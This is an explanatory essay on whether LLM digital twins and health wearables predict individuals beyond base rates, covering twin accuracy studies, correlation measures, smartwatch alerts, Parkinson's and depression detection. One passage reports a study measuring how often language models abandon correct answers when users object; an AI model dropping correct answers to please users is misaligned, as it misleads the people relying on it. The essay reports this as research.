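Most people think honesty matters and disapprove of shoplifting, so a model can usually predict someone's answers on both subjects without knowing anything about them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 new studies on people from the Twin-2K-500 panel and on their twins to find out how much of a twin's accuracy comes from such general knowledge.

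### Nineteen new studies of the same people

Between April and June 2025, 1,784 members of the panel took part in at least one of the studies, on subjects including hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and misinformation. Peng and colleagues chose 164 outcomes in advance, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins ran on GPT-4.1. Each received its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then answered the same new questions as the person.

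The researchers gave partial credit for close answers, as in the original study of the panel. They compared the full twins with versions that had less information, and with random answers.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full personal data | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers (no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

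The full twins beat random answers by 0.119, but a model given no information about the person beat random answers by 0.105. Demographic facts such as age, income and political party added 0.012. The hundreds of other answers added 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

The last column shows how well the twins told people apart. For each outcome, the researchers correlated the twins' answers with the people's answers across all participants, then averaged the results. The full twins' average correlation was 0.197, which means their answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. Some of that correlation may not reflect knowledge of people, since the model with no personal information reached 0.080. It could do so because participants saw different versions of some questions, and the model's answers varied with the version.

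People's inconsistency cannot explain a figure as low as 0.197. By Spearman's formula, a perfect measure of people's stable views would score that low only if the reliability of their answers were about 0.04, and survey answers are usually far more reliable.

Personal data improved the correlation but not the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people who have similar demographics and rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the full twins' answers put the two people in the right order.

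Weak personal information can even make predictions worse. Suppose the twins' answers have the same average as people's answers, correlate with them at *r*, and have a standard deviation *s* times as large. As a multiple of the variance of people's answers, the twins' average squared error is

1 + *s*² − 2*rs*.

If a model gives everyone the average answer, *s* = 0 and the error is 1. If *r* is 0.2 and the twins vary as much as people do, the error rises to 1.6. With the same *r*, the error is lowest, at 0.96, when the twins vary a fifth as much as people do. When *r* is this low, a model whose predictions differ widely from person to person will usually be less accurate than one that gives everyone the average answer.

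The problem seems to lie partly in the data. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model, XGBoost, on other participants' answers to each new question. Even when trained on the full personal data of 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people, which is impressive because they had seen nobody's answers to the new questions. A better method might get more out of the data, since 650 people is a small sample for learning which of 500 answers matter. But replacing GPT-4.1 with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not help, and the best version of the twins reached only 0.232.

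Park and colleagues' newer twins did better. When given an interview, they improved on a forecast from the whole sample's answers by 21%. The two findings are compatible because Park and colleagues asked about people's lives and political views, which the interview had covered, while most of the new studies asked about things less closely related to the information the twins had been given.

### Five distortions

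Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins misrepresented people.

They call the first insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The full twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information (an average difference of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (0.252).

The second is stereotyping, since the full twins were even closer to the demographic twins (0.132). Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release about the study, gives the example of a twin that answers like an average woman instead of a particular one.

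The third is representation bias. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and religious attendance.

The fourth is ideological bias. For example, the twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did and were more accepting of hiring algorithms.

The fifth is hyper-rationality, the tendency to give answers that are too well informed and too well reasoned. However, the twins sometimes showed human biases. They had a strong preference for the default option in a well-known experiment but not in a new one designed to test the same effect, probably because they had learned the published result in training.

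Peng and colleagues suggest judging future twins partly by whether they vary as much as people do. That standard makes sense for simulating a population, but by the formula above, twins with a correlation of 0.2 would predict individuals less accurately if they varied that much.

### Two kinds of correlation

Park and colleagues report much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, partly because the two groups calculate them differently. Park and colleagues correlate the twin's answers with the person's across questions, one person at a time, while Peng and colleagues correlate them across people, one question at a time.

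The invented example below shows how much the two can differ. Three people rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7. Each cell gives the person's answer, then their twin's.

| | Honesty is important | I enjoy parties | Shoplifting is acceptable | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7, 6 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 0.98 |
| Bob | 6, 5 | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 1.00 |
| Carl | 5, 6 | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | 0.92 |
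| Correlation across people | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Across questions, the twins look almost perfect, with an average correlation of 0.97. They get this score because they rate honesty above shoplifting, as everyone does, which anyone could have predicted without meeting Ann, Bob or Carl.

Correlating down a column removes this advantage. All the answers in a column are to the same question, so knowing that honesty is popular doesn't help predict who values it most. The twins fail to predict this. For example, Ann rates honesty higher than Carl does, but their twins rate it the same.

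Actual digital twins show the same pattern. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested newer models on tasks from Twin-2K-500. Correlations across questions were medium to large and well above those from random answers. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than expected by chance. Yet the best models' accuracy was 72%, the same as in the original study of the panel.

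A model that just describes an average person can still have good average accuracy. Checking its accuracy separately for people at the extremes of a trait is a simple way to detect this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* gave several older models, including GPT-4, a person's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The posts did not consistently improve the models' answers. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait, where a typical answer is nearly right, and were less reliable for people at the extremes.

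### Swapping the twins

A more direct check is to predict each person's answers using someone else's twin. If Ann's twin contains information specific to Ann, it should predict her answers better than Bob's twin does.

In the example above, each twin is off by one point on every question, so the average squared error is 1. If we match each person with the other two people's twins, the squared errors range from 0 to 4 but also average 1, so on average the twins predict the other people as well as they predict their own person.

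This result agrees with the correlations of 0 because, for any one question, giving people the wrong twin increases the average squared error by twice the covariance between people's answers and their twins' answers. If the covariance is zero, swapping twins doesn't change the average squared error.

Passing the test shows that a twin can distinguish between people, but it may be able to do that from demographics alone. A retired conservative farmer's twin will probably predict that farmer better than a liberal student's twin will. A stricter version would swap twins only between people of the same age, sex, education and political party. If a person's own twin still predicted them better than the swapped twin did, it would contain information about that person beyond those demographics.

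In the HugAgent benchmark, Li and colleagues swapped people's interviews. GPT-4o passed this basic version of the test, but only when the interview was on the same topic as the question.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 language models to predict their own behavior, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models could see the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their own behavior at 0.27, which on its own looks like a little self-knowledge. But the same predictions correlated with other models' behavior at 0.25, and asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked just as well as asking a model about itself. The models seem to have been describing AI systems in general.

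Binder and colleagues got their more favorable result from models they had trained to predict themselves. Blandfort and Pawar also tried training, which improved the models' predictions of the behavior they were trained on but changed that behavior too.

They also estimated how much of the measurable variation in behavior was specific to each model, a check that tests of digital twins need too. If all the models behave alike, swapping them cannot make a difference, however accurate each model's self-knowledge is. The model-specific share was about 4% on a test of which academic subjects were hard for the models, but as much as 97% on some tests of whether they followed rules while carrying out tasks. A swap that changes nothing is informative only when this share is high. Similarly, swapping twins on a question about shoplifting would show little, because people hardly disagree about it.

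People who know someone can judge a model's imitation of that person, in place of a statistical test. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), strangers and acquaintances chose between a real person's replies and replies from models that had the person's private messages. Strangers chose some of the models' replies at least as often as the real ones, but acquaintances preferred the real replies. The study had only five strangers and seven acquaintances, so it is mainly useful as a demonstration that a reply can sound human without sounding like a particular person.

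Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, set a harder standard by comparing a model with a person's friends. They built a chatbot from ten years of one researcher's messages. Friends and colleagues acted as judges, chatting with the bot and with another friend impersonating the researcher, without knowing which was which. The judges took the bot for the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, too few to rule out chance. Imitating how someone writes is also a different skill from predicting what they will do.

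### Attraction and life outcomes

Studies of attraction offer an especially clear way to separate knowledge of one person from knowledge of people in general. In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), the psychologists Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel collected more than 100 measures of single people's traits and of what they wanted in a partner. The participants then went on four-minute speed dates and rated their attraction to each person they met.

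The researchers divided attraction into three parts: how attracted a person is to people in general, how attractive that person is to people in general, and one person's particular attraction to another, which the first two parts don't explain. A random forest, the same kind of model that predicted German job seekers' employment, explained 4% to 18% of the first part and 7% to 27% of the second. It could not predict the third part at all.

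A dating service with this model could therefore identify popular people, and a client might well like the ones it recommended. But it could not predict whom this client would like more than other clients do. The participants' own accounts of what they wanted didn't help either. Other data, such as a recording of the first minute of the date, may still predict this particular attraction, but the questionnaires did not.

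The Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, tested whether large amounts of data make individual lives predictable. The organizers gave 160 research teams records with almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 American families, from a child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted.

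The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only about 5% for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four predictors, which were the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth and, usually, an earlier measurement of the outcome. The challenge took place before modern language models, so it doesn't show how well current technology would do. But it was early evidence that a long file on someone may add little to a few facts about their family and what has happened to them before.

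### A model that beats another person

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) report a result that sounds much more favorable to models. They wrote 28 short life stories, varied details such as income and age at death, and showed pairs of them to Americans, who chose which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4.

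| Compared with a person's choice | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

The model predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, even though it was prompted only to answer as an adult living in the United States. Abdel Haq and colleagues warn that it would be "wrong to conclude that LLMs know our preferences better than we do ourselves". The other participants were also choosing for themselves and had not been asked to predict anyone else's choice.

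The researchers separated two reasons why one person's choices poorly predict another's. The first is that people are inconsistent. If each person chooses at random with probability *ν* and otherwise picks the life they truly prefer, their choices on two occasions correlate at (1 − *ν*)². A correlation of 0.49 therefore means that people choose at random about 30% of the time. The second is that people want different things. After removing the randomness, the researchers estimate that on average 80% of people truly prefer one life in a pair and 20% prefer the other.

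GPT-5.4's choices were much less random, and they matched the majority's true preference in an estimated 86% of pairs, or 92% with reasoning. These estimates are imprecise, but they explain the result, because a stranger's choice reflects the stranger's own tastes and some randomness, while the model's mostly reflects what the majority wants.

Given the same figures, a model that knew nothing about any individual and always picked the majority's preference would match about 71% of people's choices. People repeated 74% of their own choices, so by the usual measure the model's normalized accuracy would be about 0.96. A model that knew each person's true preference would match about 85%, so knowing the individual could add at most about 14 percentage points.

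GPT-5.4 predicted individuals hardly any better when the researchers gave it personal information. They told the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the person's answers to eight questions on subjects such as risk, money and the importance of a long life. Abdel Haq and colleagues report in an appendix that the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for direct answers but fell from 0.36 to 0.33 with reasoning. Many of the model's choices changed, so it did use the information, but overall the changes did not bring its choices closer to the person's. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a similar finding from another set of psychological tests, where giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals.

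### When a stranger's experience is the better guide

The life-story study cannot show whether general knowledge beats self-knowledge, because its participants were not forecasting anything. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, came closer to testing this. Female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and a profile he had written, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him.

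The women who saw the other woman's rating made predictions with roughly half the average error of the others. A second experiment, in which students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, gave the same result. Participants still believed that information about the event itself would have helped them more. The experiments were small, with 25 women and 88 students, but their results fit a large body of research on how poorly people forecast their feelings.

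A single stranger's report is a very rough base rate, but it was still more useful than imagining the date. If a model predicted that every woman would feel as the previous one had, it could easily be more accurate than women who relied on the photograph and profile. Whether it would know those women better than they knew themselves depends on what counts as knowing a person.

The case for applying group statistics to individuals draws on a long debate about prediction in medicine and psychology. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed nearly 100 comparisons between experts' judgments of individuals and simple statistical rules. The rules did as well or better in almost every one. Experts often objected that statistics about groups do not apply to a unique individual. Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied that, by this reasoning, someone forced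 to play Russian roulette once would have no reason to prefer a gun with one bullet to a gun with five.

Base rates are surely evidence about individuals, and it is hard to separate them exactly from individual knowledge. A forecast about a 40-year-old woman can be based on women of 40, then on women of 40 who voted in the last two elections, and then on those who also said they would vote this time. Even a person's own history is a record of how often they have done something before. If general knowledge did not count at all, very little of what friends know about each other would count either.

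A forecast that is the same for everyone is systematically wrong about anyone unusual. In the life-story study, a model that always followed the majority would misjudge the true preference whenever a person was in the minority, which is one case in five. A friend who was less accurate overall might get several of those cases right, and those are the cases where people would be most likely to say that someone really knew them.

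Gilbert and colleagues' result also leaves open what the women were wrong about. They may have known their own tastes but misjudged the man, since it is hard to tell from a photograph and a profile what someone is like to talk to. The previous woman's rating was evidence about him. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel's division of attraction shows why that rating could help predict the next woman's, since some people are more attractive than others to nearly everyone. A model could likewise make useful predictions about which dates will go well without having any information about the woman that she lacks.

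The better argument is therefore that this shouldn't be called knowledge of the person. Someone choosing between their own forecast and a more accurate one still has good reason to use the more accurate one, wherever its accuracy comes from. But the claim that a model knows people better than they know themselves depends on where the accuracy comes from, and accuracy that comes from a base rate doesn't support it.

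Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of knowledge by giving people the base rate before they make their forecasts. If people then do as well as the model, its advantage was knowledge of people in general. If the model still does better, it may know something about the individual, or people may be using the base rate badly. Gilbert and colleagues' participants undervalued the other woman's report, so in a fair test researchers would also tell people how well such reports have predicted others' reactions.

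People should still be free to depart from the base rate, because they sometimes know about an exception. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies, but he has just broken his leg. A German job seeker with a signed contract is a similar case. But people may see too many exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl found that experts who could overrule a statistical rule usually did worse than the rule alone. People forecasting their own lives have even more reasons to think that their case is special.

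## Health and mood changes detected before the person notices

Illness is a good test of whether a device can detect something about a person that the person hasn't noticed, because a laboratory test or a heart trace can confirm or rule out the illness without relying on anyone's opinion. But most studies show only that a device detects an illness before the person takes a test or sees a doctor, not before the person feels that anything is wrong.

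### Infections and resting heart rate

Resting heart rate often rises during an infection. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Tejaswini Mishra and colleagues searched people's past smartwatch records for unusual heart rates and detected 63% of infections before symptoms began. In *Machine learning-based optimization of pre-symptomatic COVID-19 detection through smartwatch* (2022), Cho, Kim and colleagues reanalyzed usable data from 29 of the infected people. Using resting heart rate alone, the original method found warning signs in 15 of them and a newer method in 21. A version that also used step counts found signs in 24 but gave more false alarms among 74 uninfected people than the original method did.

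Mishra then worked with a larger team that sent people alerts during daily life. For *Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data*, Alavi, Bogu and colleagues (2021) enrolled 3,318 people and sent daily alerts to 2,117 of them. The main algorithm calculated a person's average resting heart rate between midnight and 7 a.m. and compared it with the median of their earlier nights. If it was about four beats a minute above that median on successive nights, the person saw a red alert in an app.

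The main results cover 84 people who reported a positive COVID-19 test and had enough watch data. Of these, 67 (80%) had a red alert in the 21 days up to the start of their symptoms, or up to their positive test if they had none. The algorithm detected 53 of the 66 people with symptoms by the day symptoms began, with a median lead of three days. It also detected 14 of the 18 people who never had symptoms, and these 14 are the most likely to have had a change that their watch registered but they never noticed.

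However, the 80% counts any alert within three weeks as a success, and some alerts would occur in that time by chance. People who tested negative averaged 1.3 red alerts over three weeks, compared with 3.4 for infected people. Red alerts tended to come in runs, and the runs that uninfected people described in the app lasted about three and a half days on average. If that was typical, roughly 30% of uninfected people would have had at least one alert in any three weeks. Correcting the 80% for chance alerts at that rate leaves about 71%.

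Some alerts also came suspiciously early. Alavi and colleagues note that symptoms typically start several days to just over a week after infection. Cho and colleagues' newer method detected the first unusual reading about 11 days before symptoms on average, so some of these readings probably came before the person was infected.

Alavi and colleagues report a specificity of 87.7%, which is the share of daily alerts sent to presumably uninfected people that were green. Unlike the 80%, which is a share of people, this is a share of days. The remaining 12.3% amounted to 12,186 red alerts over the whole study. The 84 infected people had about 290 red alerts in total during the three weeks that counted, so only about 2% of all these red alerts came shortly before a known infection.

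Many of the other alerts had a real cause, such as stress, alcohol, hard exercise, high altitude, a vaccination or another infection. Red alerts were 1.4 times as common over the winter holidays. The watch correctly measured a raised heart rate but not its cause, which someone who had been drinking the night before usually knew. In a survey, 73% of people who received alerts found their frequency acceptable, and they could usually link the alerts to something unusual they had done or felt. The watch and its owner therefore had different information, as did the random forest and the German job seekers.

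The study is less informative about when people noticed they were ill. Fifty of the 84 had tested positive before they enrolled, so they had to remember when their symptoms began. The other 34 could see their alerts, and a red one may have led them to look for symptoms or take a test.

### How often an alert is right

False alarms matter because most people do not have the illness. Suppose 1% of a population of 10,000 has a disease, and a device alerts 90% of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and gives no alert to 95% of those who don't (its specificity). It alerts 90 of the 100 ill people and 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only 90 of the 585 alerts, about 15%, are right.

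The same device does much better where the disease is more common.

| Share of people who are ill | Correct alerts per 10,000 people | False alerts per 10,000 people | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

An alert is informative even when most alerts are false. An ill person is 18 times as likely as a healthy one to get an alert (0.90 / 0.05), so an alert multiplies the odds of illness by 18. At a prevalence of 1%, it raises the odds from 1:99 to 18:99, and the probability from 1% to 15%.

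But a person who gets an alert, feels fine and says they are well will be right 85% of the time. A model that tells everyone they are well is 99% accurate, compared with 95% for the device, even though it never finds anyone who is ill. Comparing probability forecasts is more sensible. Forecasting a 1% chance of illness for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.0099. Forecasting 15% after an alert and 0.1% otherwise improves the score by about 13%, to 0.0086.

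Daily monitoring makes the problem worse. If a device gives a healthy person a false alarm on 5% of days, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. In practice, false alarms cluster, as they did in Alavi and colleagues' study, so fewer people get one, but those who do may get several in a row.

### Irregular heart rhythms

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. It can come and go, and some people who have it feel nothing. Watches check for it by shining light into the skin to measure the pulse. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, can confirm it.

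The Apple Heart Study monitored 419,297 people who had not previously reported having atrial fibrillation. According to *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, 2,161 of them (0.52%) were notified of an irregular pulse over a median of 117 days. The researchers then mailed them an ECG patch to wear for up to a week. Of the 450 people who returned a patch with usable data, 34% had atrial fibrillation while wearing it.

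The other 66% were not necessarily false alarms, because the irregular rhythm could have stopped before the patch arrived. A better check is whether the patch was recording an irregular rhythm when the watch sent a further notification, and it was for 84% of those notifications. But the 450 usable patches came from only about a fifth of the people notified, who may have differed from the rest.

Apple and Fitbit set strict conditions to limit false alarms. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*, Apple's algorithm required at least five of six consecutive one-minute readings to be irregular within 48 hours, and Fitbit's required at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm. In a similar study of more than 400,000 Fitbit users, 1% received a notification. In both studies, the rate was above 3% among people aged 65 or older, who are more likely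 to have atrial fibrillation.

Strict conditions also lead to missed cases, which these studies could not count because people without a notification did not receive a patch. The sensitivity of watches in different populations is unknown, according to *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, a perspective article from November 2025. Measuring it requires a device that records heart rhythm continuously. Wasserlauf, Vogel and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF*, compared watches with implanted heart monitors for six months, but their participants had already been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation.

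The heart studies come closer than the other evidence on early detection to showing that a device detected something its wearer did not know about. The participants knew of no diagnosis, and the ECG result did not depend on their opinion. But an ECG can't show whether someone had already felt their heart fluttering and ignored it.

### Parkinson's disease and the date of diagnosis

Most people diagnosed with Parkinson's disease have already lost more than half of the brain cells whose death causes its typical slowness and tremor. Detecting the disease years earlier could help researchers test drugs that might protect the remaining cells. Schalkamp, Peall and colleagues (2023), in *Wearable movement-tracking data identify Parkinson's disease years before clinical diagnosis*, looked for early signs in UK Biobank, a health study of more than 500,000 people. Between 2013 and 2015, 103,712 participants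 provided data from a wrist-worn motion sensor, most for one week.

Health records showed that 196 of these people were diagnosed with Parkinson's more than two years after their week with the sensor, and 4.3 years after it on average. During that week, they already moved less between 7 a.m. and midnight than people of the same age and sex who stayed free of the disease. The researchers found no such reduction before the diagnosis of any other disorder they examined, including dementia and depression.

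How well the sensor predicts the disease depends heavily on the comparison group. The researchers scored their models by precision, the share of flagged people who are later diagnosed, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. Random guessing would score the same as the share of future patients in the sample. With 113 future patients and 113 matched healthy people, guessing would score 0.50, and a model using average movement, age and sex scored 0.78. With the same 113 patients and 33,009 other people, guessing would score 0.003, and the model scored 0.06, or 0.07 when it also used details of sleep and activity.

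A score of 0.07 is about 20 times better than guessing, and higher than the researchers got from genetics (0.01), lifestyle (0.03) or a list of recognized early symptoms (0.01). It also means about 93% of the people the model flagged, on average, would not receive a diagnosis during the study. The researchers present the model as a screening tool that could help select people for closer examination or drug trials.

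The researchers measured the time until a recorded diagnosis, and people can notice symptoms long before that. Publicity for the study claimed more. In the title of its 2023 release, *Smart watches could detect Parkinson's*, the UK Dementia Research Institute said detection could come up to seven years before "hallmark symptoms" appear. In *Detecting Early Parkinson's with a Wearable Movement-Tracking Device*, the Parkinson's Foundation asked readers to imagine a watch detecting the disease "before you knew something was wrong".

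A large survey suggests that people with Parkinson's often notice symptoms long before they are diagnosed. Practical Neurology's *Which Parkinson Disease Symptoms Appear Earliest?* (2026) reports on 5,797 people with the disease who described their early symptoms. Trouble with sleep, emotional changes and problems with automatic functions of the body had frequently begun more than ten years before diagnosis. These accounts relied on memory, and the diagnosis may have led people to reinterpret years of ordinary bad sleep. Few would have suspected Parkinson's at the time, but noticing a symptom is a different kind of self-knowledge from knowing its cause. A device that identifies only the cause of symptoms a person has already noticed is doing what a doctor does.

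Some of the future patients may already have been diagnosed when they wore the sensor. In *Delayed Disease Onset Report in UK Biobank*, Zolfaghari, Kouchache and colleagues (2025) examined 786 people whose Parkinson's diagnosis appeared in both their health records and their own reports. In 97% of cases, the person gave an earlier date than the records, typically by five to seven years. That gap is longer than the average lead of 4.3 years that Schalkamp and colleagues found, so some wearers may have been living with the disease for years when the sensor detected it.

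The size of this problem is uncertain. Schalkamp and colleagues identified patients from self-reports as well as records, which should have caught some of the late entries. But Zolfaghari and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the 3,979 people with Parkinson's had both. The two groups continued the discussion in letters to *Movement Disorders* in 2026.

If the models had learned to recognize people who already had the disease, they should do worse on people who are at risk but don't yet have it. In *Wearable Movement‐Tracking for Prodromal Parkinson's Disease Detection*, Kahl, Schalkamp and colleagues (2026) tested this on German and British volunteers with a sleep disorder in which people act out their dreams. Nearly 90% of people with the disorder eventually develop Parkinson's or a related dementia. The models, which Schalkamp and colleagues had trained on matched pairs, ranked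 a random person with the disorder above a random healthy one 62% of the time in the British group and 59% in the German group, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for future patients in UK Biobank had been 72%.

Kahl and colleagues conclude that the original models may detect early clinical disease instead of a stage before it. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The new groups were small, the drop in the British group was not statistically significant, and the researchers could not calculate five of the 81 measurements the models use. The volunteers may also have been further from a diagnosis than the people in UK Biobank, or have had different daily routines.

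Few other studies can settle the question. *Digital biomarkers derived from wearable and portable devices in prodromal Parkinson's disease* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies of people at risk. Most compared groups at a single point in time, and few followed people to see who developed the disease. One German study followed 696 people, of whom only 16 developed Parkinson's.

### Depression and the words people post

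No blood test or heart trace can confirm depression. A doctor diagnoses it largely from what the patient says, so the criterion is less independent of the person than it is for an infection.

In a well-known 2018 study, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues tried to predict depression diagnoses in medical records from patients' Facebook posts. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* reports an area under the curve of 0.72 for 683 patients, which means that, given one patient with a diagnosis and one without, the model ranked the diagnosed patient higher 72% of the time. The team described the method as a "(rough) screening technology" in a post that *Social Impact of Psychological Research on Well-Being Shared in Social Media* quotes.

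In *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, researchers analyzed about 20 million words of Facebook posts by 999 patients. Using the posts improved predictions over demographics alone for 18 of 21 groups of medical conditions, including depression, anxiety and diabetes. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness* used Facebook posts and images to distinguish people with schizophrenia or mood disorders from healthy volunteers more than a year before the patients' first psychiatric hospitalization.

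People usually enter a psychiatric hospital only after a long period of illness, so these results don't show that the models detected the illness a year before the patients did. Some of the differences in the posts grew as hospitalization approached, as we would expect if symptoms were getting worse. The patients also used words for anger and other negative emotions differently from the volunteers. Someone who writes that they feel miserable has noticed it, and a model that reads the post is relying on their self-report. The patient may not have recognized the misery as an illness, and a model could help them do so, as could a friend who read the same posts.

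Many studies check their predictions against a questionnaire instead of a diagnosis. Depression questionnaires ask people, for example, how often they have felt down or slept badly. In *Head versus heart*, researchers predicted people's depression scores from their Facebook posts with a correlation of 0.31. Age and gender alone gave 0.25, and combining them with the posts gave 0.32. Squaring these correlations shows that age and gender explained about 6% of the variation in scores, and that the posts added about 4 percentage points.

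Even a much better result on a questionnaire could not show that a model detects depression before the person does. Like most tests of digital twins, a questionnaire scores the model against the person's own answers, so it would mark a model wrong for correctly flagging someone who was depressed without realizing it.

A questionnaire can still serve as the criterion if it comes later. Researchers could select people who report no symptoms today, then have both the model and the participants predict the participants' answers three months later. If the model did better, it would have predicted a change that the person did not expect. But it might not have detected an existing depression, because some participants will have become depressed after losing a job or a partner during those three months.

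### Suicide attempts and what patients say

Researchers can identify a suicide attempt without relying on the person's current opinion of their own mood, and one study compared a computerized test with people's own predictions. *New Methods for Assessing Rapid Changes in Suicide Risk* describes the test, a version of the implicit association test, a timed sorting task, that Matthew Nock and colleagues adapted to suicide. People sort words related to death, life, themselves and others as fast as they can. If someone is faster when "death" and "me" share a key than when "life" and "me" do, researchers infer that the person associates themselves with death.

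In 2010, Nock and colleagues reported that an implicit association test predicted later suicide attempts by psychiatric emergency patients better than the patients or their clinicians did. Most studies of early detection don't include people's predictions about themselves.

But patients may have known more than they told the researchers. People who say they might attempt suicide can expect others to intervene, and some do not want that. According to *Slower motor speed as a predictor of suicide attempts in high-risk youth*, most patients who die by suicide had told healthcare providers that they did not intend it. Medvedeva, Enikolopov and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit attitudes toward death and associations with suicide risk*, justify using the test by saying that people at risk are often "unable or unwilling" to talk about it. The test would detect something the person did not know only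 in those who were unable. This difference may hardly matter to a clinician deciding how to keep a patient safe.

*Suicidality and mood* compared changes in an online sample's stated desire to die with changes in its results on the implicit tests. The stated desire changed first, by an hour over the course of the day and by two months in longer trends. If the tests detected suicidal thoughts before people were aware of them, the test results would have changed first. These patterns come from a large sample, so the order could still be reversed in some individuals. The paper also cites work on social attitudes such as racism, where the implicit measure changed first more often than the stated attitude did.

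Later research on the test is mixed. A systematic review cited in *Understanding suicidal pathways through the lens of a Dual-System Model of Suicidality* judged its predictive power adequate but found few studies. A related task, which measures how much words about suicide slow people down when they name the color of the letters, classified people poorly in a meta-analysis. *Alterations in performance and discriminating power of the death/suicide implicit association test* (Ruch, Bridge and colleagues, 2024) reports that the test's ability to identify people at risk changes with age. It is also unclear whether such tasks improve predictions once clinicians have considered established risk factors. Suicide attempts are rare even in most high-risk groups, so a positive result on a moderately accurate test will usually be a false alarm.

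### Dating what the person noticed

To test whether a device detects illness before the person notices, a study needs to record what people notice as they notice it. In a study of infections, participants could wear a watch and report each morning whether they feel unwell in any way and how likely they think they are to test positive that week. The researchers would hide the watch's predictions from participants so that an alert could not prompt anyone to look for symptoms. They would also test everyone on a fixed schedule, because testing people only when they feel ill or see an alert would miss infections that neither the person nor the watch detected.

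An early detection would count only if the watch gave a high probability, the test was later positive, and the person had reported nothing unusual up to that point. The researchers could then score the watch's forecasts and the person's over all days, including the many when nobody was ill, and check whether adding the watch's forecasts to the person's made them more accurate.

For Parkinson's, the study would have to last for years. A neurologist would examine participants at the start, to exclude people who already had the disease, and then every year. Before each examination, participants would say whether they had noticed slower movement, a weaker sense of smell or worse sleep, and whether a doctor had ever mentioned Parkinson's to them. Their answers would distinguish people who had noticed nothing, people with unexplained symptoms and people who already had a diagnosis. UK Biobank's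 records could not show when participants first noticed symptoms or when a doctor first mentioned Parkinson's.

Sealed predictions are harder to justify when a warning could save someone's life. Researchers could delay a watch's infection alerts for a few days at little risk to a healthy volunteer, but they could not withhold a credible warning of a suicide attempt. If clinicians act on that warning and prevent the attempt, the correct prediction will look like a false alarm.

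## Which later judgment should count as the right answer

There is no equivalent of a laboratory test for whether a job, a house or a marriage suits someone, so researchers who want to check whether a model knows what suits a person usually rely on that person's own later judgment. People's judgments vary with when they are asked and what they are asked, so the choice of which judgment to use can determine whether the model or the person seems to know better.

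### One job move, several verdicts

Suppose Ruth, an accountant, gets a job offer in another city. A model with years of her messages estimates an 80% chance that the move will suit her, while Ruth estimates 40%. She moves anyway, because her partner wants to.

Researchers could score the two forecasts against at least five kinds of judgment. They could ask Ruth how satisfied she is at the time, or ask later how satisfied she remembers being. They could ask whether she regrets the move, after a month or after years. They could tell her everything relevant about how things turned out, let her think it over, and ask whether she endorses the choice. Or they could see whether she makes the same choice again when she can.

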